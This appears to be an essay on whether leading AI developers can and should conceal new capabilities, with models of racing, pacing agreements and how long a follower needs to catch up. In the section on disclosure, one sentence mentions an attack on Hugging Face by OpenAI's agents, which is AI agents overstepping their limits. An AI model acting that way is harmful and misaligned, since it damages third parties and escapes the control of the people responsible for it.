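In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and released it only to selected partners through a programme called Project Glasswing. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) says that Anthropic's staff had been able to use the model for at least six weeks by then. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had tried an early version in March. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR estimated that the model had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person at least 16 hours.

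Most rivals had no access to Mythos Preview, but they learned that a model could do this kind of hacking. They could also estimate Anthropic's pace. The LessWrong post *over eight months of progress in two* used a general index of test scores to argue that Anthropic had made about half a year's normal progress in two months.

Anthropic's partners might have revealed the model's existence even if the company had announced nothing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Anyone following those disclosures could have guessed that defenders had a new tool. But the spike came two months after the announcement, so a rival relying on it would have found out late.

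OpenAI has shown far more of what an unreleased model can do. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it announced the release of results from an internal model. The 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, came from a test on roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, an expensive version of OpenAI's chatbot.

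OpenAI withheld the prompts and the model's name, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The estimate of the computing used may still help a rival, because it suggests that such results do not need an enormous search for each problem.

It is less clear how much rivals should believe. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, replied that people should treat this as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. A computer check can show that a proof is correct, but not that a machine found it alone in three hours. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*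 (2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results had such a check, and that experts found an error that led to the withdrawal of three papers within two days.

Mathematics is still one of the easiest fields in which to prove that a model has a capability without giving others access to it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had found the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, with Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians had checked it with several programs by the next day. A company that claims its model is good at running experiments or planning a business has nothing comparable to publish.

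### Selling a model while hiding its method

A company that sells a model cannot hide most of what the model can do, but it can hide how it achieved those abilities, as OpenAI did with o1's raw reasoning. That protection can fail, as it did with a loophole found in August 2026.

Companies can hide more by selling only a weaker model. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) includes an interview with a researcher who expected companies to keep their largest models and use them to train cheaper ones for sale. The researcher thought releasing the largest model would be uneconomical and would let rivals distil it. If companies kept it private, customers would see what the cheaper model could do but would have to guess what the largest one could do.

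Anthropic gave an unusually clear example of showing what is possible without showing how when it let METR study its internal data between 12 August and 29 October 2026. METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR roughly estimated that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

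Anthropic allowed METR to publish those conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his full statement. He evidently thought rivals would gain much more from knowing what drove the speed-up than from knowing it had happened.

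However, the published part did include some information about method. METR said it was confident that faster growth in computing had not caused the speed-up, and that AI assistance probably explained most of it. This rules out one of the four possible routes in the model and points to another. An outsider who tracked only Anthropic's chip purchases would therefore have missed the change.

### Models that only employees use

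Deployment lag is the time between a developer gaining a capability and outsiders being able to see it. METR's report provides some of the best evidence that this lag matters. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic had three unreleased models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. METR also listed an unreleased model from 2022.

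Anthropic's progress looks slower when its unreleased models are left out. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7 times, and METR got 1.9 after adding scores from newer, unreleased models. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in both figures. But thezvi argues that anyone looking only at public models could have explained the data as a single jump with Mythos, and that the internal scores make this explanation untenable. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with private evidence and concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

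The next table shows how long outsiders had to wait for several recent models.

| Model | In internal use by | First public sign | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's olympiad model | July 2025 | Its score, the same month | None planned for months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least six weeks before the April 2026 announcement | Leaked draft material, late March 2026 | To selected partners only at first |
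| GPT-6 Astra | 1 August 2026 at the latest | Ten mathematical results around 1 August | Early September 2026 |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | 1 September 2026 at the latest | A proof, 8 September | None by 29 November |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | Training finished in July 2026 | METR's report, 5 November | None by 5 November |

OpenAI usually showed outsiders what its models could do long before it let them use the models. The 8 September proof in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) appeared three days after the agents found it, but almost three months later nobody outside could use the model. Claude Mythos Preview was revealed accidentally in late March 2026, when Fortune reported on draft material that Anthropic had left in an unsecured data store. Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing the model. Outsiders learned of Anthropic's Model 2 at least three months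 after it finished training, and only because Anthropic had invited METR in.

These figures are minimums, and they come from companies that eventually disclosed something. A model that a company has hidden completely would not be in the table.

Some people go further and suspect that laboratories hold much better finished models in reserve, but this is unproven. METR's report shows that one company had three unreleased models stronger than its public ones, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford says AI companies in general have stronger unreleased models. But two of the three had finished training only in the last few months before the report, and developers normally spend weeks or months testing a model before they sell it. A model can also be too expensive to offer to millions of customers.

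Companies can also get more out of the same model by running it with more computing. Wildeford guessed that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing as ordinary customers do. If that is even roughly right, some of the gap between what insiders and outsiders see comes from how much computing each can use, and would exist even if the company had no secret model.

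METR could not rule out a reserve either. It examined only one company, its interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld a few pieces of information altogether. In the interview study, half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only 20% expected companies to release them. These answers are forecasts, so they do not show that any company is already holding such models back.

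### Why companies announce anyway

OpenAI has been open about its unreleased mathematics models. In February 2026 it published attempts at ten research problems in *Our First Proof submissions*, and in May it published a disproof of a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed around the start of August, before the announcements of September and October. Competitors learned something from each of these about what the next model could do.

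The researchers in the interview study said that capabilities become known because companies need to sell them, employees leak milestones, and the industry has a culture of boasting. Training a frontier model is expensive, and a model that nobody can buy brings in money only indirectly, by helping to build the next one.

AI companies also have reason to show investors their progress. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published its findings, so it had an interest in appearing to move quickly. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* accuses OpenAI of exaggerating its results to justify a valuation of more than $1 trillion. The mathematicians advising OpenAI had urged AI companies not to use such results as marketing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. Publishing results probably also helps companies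 recruit, since researchers tend to want credit for their work and to join the laboratory that seems to be ahead.

Some disclosure is meant to inform governments. McCandlish said he wanted outside observers and policymakers to have an independent view of progress, because most of the research happens inside a few companies. His chief executive had called in September for the industry to slow down, and a company arguing for that needs to show that AI is advancing quickly.

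A company might also announce a success to discourage its competitors. Angenendt and Ganglmair's model suggests that this works when the competitors' research is not closely related to the leader's. The leading AI laboratories use similar chips and methods, so an announcement is more likely to convince the others that they can do the same. Governments have a stronger reason to reveal a capability, since a weapon can deter enemies only if they know about it.

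In Song and Zhao's model, firms conceal a success mainly when their rivals are close to giving up. Few leading AI developers seemed close to giving up in 2026. If the model applies, they had little to gain by hiding that they had succeeded, and announcing it brought useful publicity.

### Rumours and how long a secret could last

A secret is harder to keep when more people know it. Suppose, using an invented rate, that each person who knows about a model has a one in a thousand chance of revealing it in any month. With 50 such people, the secret has about a 74% chance of lasting six months. With 500, the chance is about 5%.

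A company has to let its researchers use an internal model to benefit from it. METR's evidence included informal Slack polls in which Anthropic employees estimated how much the company's newest internal model sped up their work, so knowledge of that model had evidently spread well beyond a few people. Most of the Manhattan Project's 125,000 workers at its peak did not know what they were making, but Klaus Fuchs still told Moscow about the bomb.

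In the best-documented recent case, news of a breakthrough leaked in about two weeks. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked for almost a year on problems related to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, when they had a breakthrough on 15 August 2026. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of what followed. On 1 September, OpenAI heard rumours that two of the Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million, had been solved. It set agents running its newest internal model to work on all the open ones, and they had a Navier–Stokes proof about 88 hours after the first agent started.

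This is a remarkably quick response to a rumour, but it is unclear how much the rumour contributed. OpenAI also said it made the attempt partly because its internal model had suddenly improved, and it would probably have tried the model on famous problems soon anyway. Buckmaster asked whether the model had learned from the drafts that he and Alpöge had put into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but he says he got no answer about training. Infobae reports that OpenAI has denied using their work. If the drafts did help, OpenAI had access to the method as well as the news that a solution existed.

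OpenAI could test the rumour in days, so it did not have to be confident that the rumour was true. *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026), from the news aggregator ClawBeat, puts the cost of the attempt in the millions of dollars. If the attempt cost $5 million and being first was worth $100 million to OpenAI, a 5% chance of success would have justified it.

A rumour that a competitor had found a much better way to train models would be harder to act on. A company that heard it would not know what to try, and a serious attempt could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It would also have to decide whether the rumour was a bluff, as Beria did when he suspected that the British report on the bomb was a trap. This is harder when the competitor boasts a lot, since a true rumour may look like another boast. Reuters reported on OpenAI's Q* project ten months before o1 came out,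 and it is unclear whether the report led any rival to change its plans.

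## What secrecy about AI capabilities would gain and cost

A leading AI company can probably hide a new capability for a few weeks or months. Whether it should try depends on who would use the news and how. The news might help rivals catch up, but it might also help governments write better rules and help companies that have agreed to slow down check that their competitors are doing the same.

### Reasons to keep quiet

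*Information Hazards* (2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines an information hazard as a risk that true information will cause harm or help somebody cause it. A general idea can be hazardous without any details, and so can drawing attention to a known fact. The bombing of Hiroshima created both hazards by confirming that a bomb was practical and making Stalin care about a project he had neglected.

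Bostrom applied this thinking to AI in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He expected openness to do mostly good in the short term, but he worried about the period when developers are close to very advanced AI. Publishing code and science then could bring competitors closer together, and a developer with only a month's lead cannot spend six months on safety tests and still finish first. He was less sure that publishing capabilities would have this effect, and he favoured openness about safety techniques.

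Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman also modeled a race to develop powerful AI in which teams can go faster by neglecting safety. In their model, teams take bigger risks when they know more about one another's progress. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) develop this approach in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to examine when two rival states would pause work on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically useful work.

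Each state in the model either races or pauses. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its AI, which reduces both states' payoffs by C. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but by less when a parameter σ is larger. If two equal states have paused and one starts racing, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 82% when σ is 0.1, but only to 68% when σ is 0.2. The state gains less from racing in the second case, so a smaller danger is enough to deter it.

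The next table applies their formulas to two equal states. It shows how bad a catastrophe must be, as a multiple of the value of winning, before pausing is the better choice.

| σ | Winner's advantage W | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Both states race below the lower figure in each row and pause above the higher one. In between, each will pause only if it trusts the other to do so.

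The model by Roussel and colleagues does not show that a leader that has proved superintelligence possible, or nearly so, would make a pause easier by keeping quiet. They call the parameter σ technological uncertainty and conclude that certainty about the possibility of superintelligence encourages racing. But the two states' chances of winning always add up to 100% in their formulas, which leaves no room for doubt about whether anyone can succeed. A larger σ means only that a lead or a burst of speed counts for less, as it would if luck mattered more, and an existence proof would not change how much they count.

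Suppose that superintelligence is possible with probability q, and that if it is impossible, nobody wins and nothing goes wrong. The expected prize and the expected danger then both shrink in proportion to q, so doubt doesn't change whether racing or pausing is better. Doubt affects the choice only if racing also causes the state some loss whether or not superintelligence is possible. For example, if that loss is 0.1, and racing would otherwise be worth 0.3 more than pausing when superintelligence is possible, the state will race only if q is above one-third.

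In the quitting model, news matters most to a party that doubts the goal is worth pursuing. The leading AI companies seem to have little such doubt. Some governments may have more, since few have spent on AI as they would on a weapon they were sure would work. The best case for secrecy is therefore the one Franck and colleagues made in 1945, that other governments might enter the race more slowly if they had to guess whether the technology worked.

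### Reasons to disclose

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two companies that could agree to slow down. Each can develop its technology at any speed from zero to a fixed maximum, while safety research advances at a steady rate below that maximum. Whenever the more advanced company is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. Each company's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. A company paces, or deliberately slows its development, by advancing no faster than safety research.

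In one version of the model, a new capability stays hidden until the company deploys it, after a fixed lag. A company that breaks a pacing agreement can therefore race for the whole lag before its rival finds out. If safety research moves at half the maximum speed and the lag is six months, the company that cheats gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. The rival then races too but never catches up. Only the threat of this response keeps the companies to the agreement, so a longer lag makes cheating more attractive.

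The longest lag the agreement can survive depends on the danger. Suppose that a year of full-speed progress multiplies a company's profits by about 2.2 and cuts its rival's by about 45%, that safety research moves at half speed, and that the companies discount future profits at 30% a year. With these invented numbers, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give the following limits on the lag.

| Yearly hazard rate of disaster when ahead of safety | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
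|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | None |
| 0.12 | 4 months |
| 0.15 | 10 months |
| 0.20 | 20 months |
| 0.40 or more | Any |

At a hazard rate of 0.12, the agreement could survive a lag of about three months, which is how long Anthropic's Model 2 stayed hidden, but not a lag of six months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators such as METR track their internal research. When the danger is low, though, shortening the lag doesn't help, because the companies would rather race even if they could see everything.

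The result assumes that both companies agree about the danger and that a disaster would ruin both. A company that thinks its own models are safe, or that expects only the careless company to suffer, would have less reason to keep to the agreement.

Disclosure can also persuade people that the danger is real. Roussel and colleagues point out that a state acts on how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be, even if it is wrong. They cite a March 2023 open letter that called for a pause on anything more powerful than GPT-4 and gathered more than 30,000 signatures, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed that November, and a poll in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. People were reacting largely to models they could see, such as GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in the same month as the letter.

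In their model, this kind of warning can have the same effect as secrecy. When σ is 0.1, a state will break a pause if it thinks a catastrophe would be 1.2 times as bad as winning would be good, but not if it is convinced the catastrophe would be twice as bad. A single disclosure may therefore encourage racing by making the prize look more attainable, and discourage it by making the danger look more serious. The second effect was visible at least among company leaders in 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as one of his reasons for wanting to slow down.

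Secrecy would also leave companies to judge their own conduct. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race. If outsiders cannot see what a company's models do, they cannot tell whether it slowed down for safety, for commercial reasons or not at all. Governments would also struggle to write rules for models they did not know about.

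### Whether the two models conflict

Roussel and colleagues seem to recommend uncertainty, and Fudenberg and Koh seem to recommend transparency, but their models differ in what is unknown. In Roussel and colleagues' model, each state knows how far ahead or behind it is but not whether racing would be enough to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's, both companies know what racing would achieve but not what the other is doing. Two rivals could be unsure whether a burst of speed would decide the race and still be sure they would notice if the other tried one, and both conditions would help an agreement last.

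Researchers disagree about whether rivals should know who is ahead. Roussel and colleagues conjecture that a pause would be easier to sustain if rivals were less certain of this, as in Armstrong's model. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, a company cheats by hiding its position.

The two models differ on this because different things restrain the rivals. In Roussel and colleagues' model, states choose once and cannot respond to each other, so only fear of a catastrophe holds them back, and a state that does not know it is close behind may not be tempted to sprint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies are restrained by the threat that rivals will respond to what they see, so ignorance weakens that restraint. Concealment therefore makes more sense before there is an agreement to protect, and disclosure afterward. Switching could be awkward, because a leader that reveals a hidden model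 when it proposes a pause gives its rivals reason to suspect that it has others.

If inspectors confirmed only that a company had kept to an agreed limit, without publishing what its best model can do, rivals would learn little about what is feasible. In practice, outside evaluators have published more than that. METR, for example, reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

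### The argument over how far to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", though he was not asking companies to stop training. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* summarises his plan. First, evaluators would get the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with others, including China.

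Amodei also insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that he accepts that democracies' lead limits how much they can slow down by themselves. He had expressed a similar view in an early 2025 interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, saying that people who feared China would jump ahead if America slowed down were "absolutely correct".

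Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, but by most estimates followers were only four to eight months behind in the first half of 2026. If a country can slow down only by as much as it leads, it can't gain that much time alone. Either China has to slow down too, or a leader can lose more time than the measured lag without falling behind.

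Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported the proposal. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected it, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back China's AI. Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

Others think the American lead is large enough that the US could give up some of it. Alberto believes China is too far behind for Amodei's plan to threaten Western dominance. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that the safety rules people have proposed would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2%. Some company figures are consistent with a tenfold advantage. According to Epoch AI's *keeping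 up with the gpts*, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in a year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

Other critics doubt the idea of a race. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities it needs to lead on, by how much and for how long. He thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than demonstrates it. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares Anthropic's certainty about the contest to religious dogma. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin rejects the assumption that China would keep going if America slowed down.

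Part of a follower's progress comes from the leader, through published methods, copied outputs and perhaps the knowledge that something works. A leader that stops producing these things slows its follower too. Most of the arguments above leave this out and treat the lead as a fixed number of months that a country can use up. The relevant gap for pacing is the one that would exist after the leader slowed down, which today's lag does not measure.

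### Why a six-month lag can allow a twelve-month halt

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, distinguishes two quantities that people often confuse. Calendar lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. Halt time is how long the leader could stop completely and still be ahead.

Suppose the leader is 30 points ahead on some scale of capability. The follower gains 1 point a month from its own research and closes another 13% of the gap each month by learning from the leader. At first, learning from the leader adds 3.9 points a month, so the follower gains 4.9 points in total. If the leader has been advancing at the same rate, the follower is 30 divided by 4.9, or about six, months behind.

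If the leader now stops, the follower has less to learn each month because the gap is shrinking.

| Months since the leader stopped | Remaining gap, in points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30 |
| 3 | 17.8 |
| 6 | 9.6 |
| 9 | 4.0 |
| 12 | 0.2 |

The follower catches up after a little more than 12 months. It would have needed only six months if all of its 4.9 points of monthly progress had come from its own research. In Gan's formula, the halt time is ln(1 + δG/a)/δ, where G is the gap, a is the follower's own monthly progress and δ is the share of the gap it closes each month by learning from the leader.

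The halt time depends heavily on how much of the follower's progress comes from the leader. For a calendar lag of six months, the formula gives these values.

| Share of the follower's progress that comes from the leader | Halt time |
|---|---|
| None | 6 months |
| Half | 8.3 months |
| Four-fifths | 12.1 months |
| Nine-tenths | 15.4 months |

Nobody has measured what share of Chinese developers' progress comes from American models. Gan's figure of 81% assumes a six-month lag and a twelve-month halt time, both from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The figure is therefore how dependent the follower would have to be for the scenario to hold, not evidence that Chinese developers are that dependent. If the share is half, the leader gains a little over two months beyond the measured lag, far less than the year or two that Amodei wants.

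Slowing down is easier to sustain than stopping. In the example, a leader that moved at half its usual speed would keep a permanent lead of about 11 points, but its halt time would fall from twelve months to about seven, leaving it less time to respond if something went wrong. A leader could slow to the follower's own pace of 1 point a month, about a fifth of its usual speed, and stay ahead, although its lead would shrink almost to nothing. These results assume that the follower's own research never speeds up.

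Gan's fuller model instead assumes that computing power doubles every six months. If both countries pause and the follower secretly breaks the agreement on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up. If it waits a year before cheating, it needs 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, 5.7 months, even though the visible gap has not changed. Inspectors who took ten months to discover a breach would therefore find one that began on the first day before the follower caught up, but would be too late if it began a year into the pause.

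A shorter halt time requires more frequent checks, which eventually cost more than the countries gain from the agreement. With Gan's illustrative costs, this happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to nearly 32 months. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, too quickly for an agreement to work at the original monitoring cost. Disclosure to inspectors therefore becomes more valuable the longer a pause lasts and the closer the rivals are.

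In Gan's simulations, a rule that limits the monthly risk from the leader's own models lowers the chance that those models cause a catastrophe from 75% to 65% when the leader is considered alone. When the follower keeps racing, the same rule raises the chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the world from 80% to 97%. The rule slows the leader most near the end, when its models are most powerful, which gives the follower time to catch up and build similarly dangerous models. The percentages come from assumed hazards, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

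### What a leader can still protect

Even if rivals know that something can be done, a leader can still withhold the means of doing it. Amodei supports limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stronger protection against the theft of models, and measures against unauthorised distillation. Companies can also keep their training methods secret. Gan's simulations suggest how much some of these measures might lengthen the halt time.

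| Change | Halt time |
|---|---|
| None | 12 months |
| Halve the growth of the follower's research capacity | 13.3 months |
| Cut the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter | 13.5 months |
| Halve what the follower learns from the leader each month | 14.9 months |

The changes to the follower's own research represent restrictions on chips, and the change to its learning represents better protection of methods. Gan does not estimate the cost or feasibility of any of these changes. Halving what a follower learns would be hard, because followers learn partly from published papers and from people who change jobs.

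The best choice also depends on how much the follower relies on the leader. With a six-month lag and a twelve-month halt time, a 10% cut in either the follower's own research or what it learns from the leader adds about 0.6 months to the lag. If only half of its progress comes from the leader, the cut in research still adds 0.6 months, but the cut in learning adds only about 0.2. Chip restrictions would then be more useful than secrecy about methods, unless they push the follower to build a better chip industry of its own. A speaker quoted in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower* says many people believe that American chip restrictions have only helped Chinese companies.

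The theft of a model's trained parameters would do more damage than a gradual leak, because a rival that stole the leader's best model would have its capabilities at once, however long the halt time had been. A leader that had paused would be especially vulnerable, because it would have no newer model to restore its lead.

Safety research is the main thing a leader might want its rivals to copy. In Gan's simulation, the leader pauses for a year and the follower keeps developing its own models even after the leader has finished. The chance of a catastrophe is 94%, but it falls to 47% if the follower adopts half of the leader's progress in safety. Bostrom also favoured openness about safety, although a company may find it hard to publish only its safety research, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.
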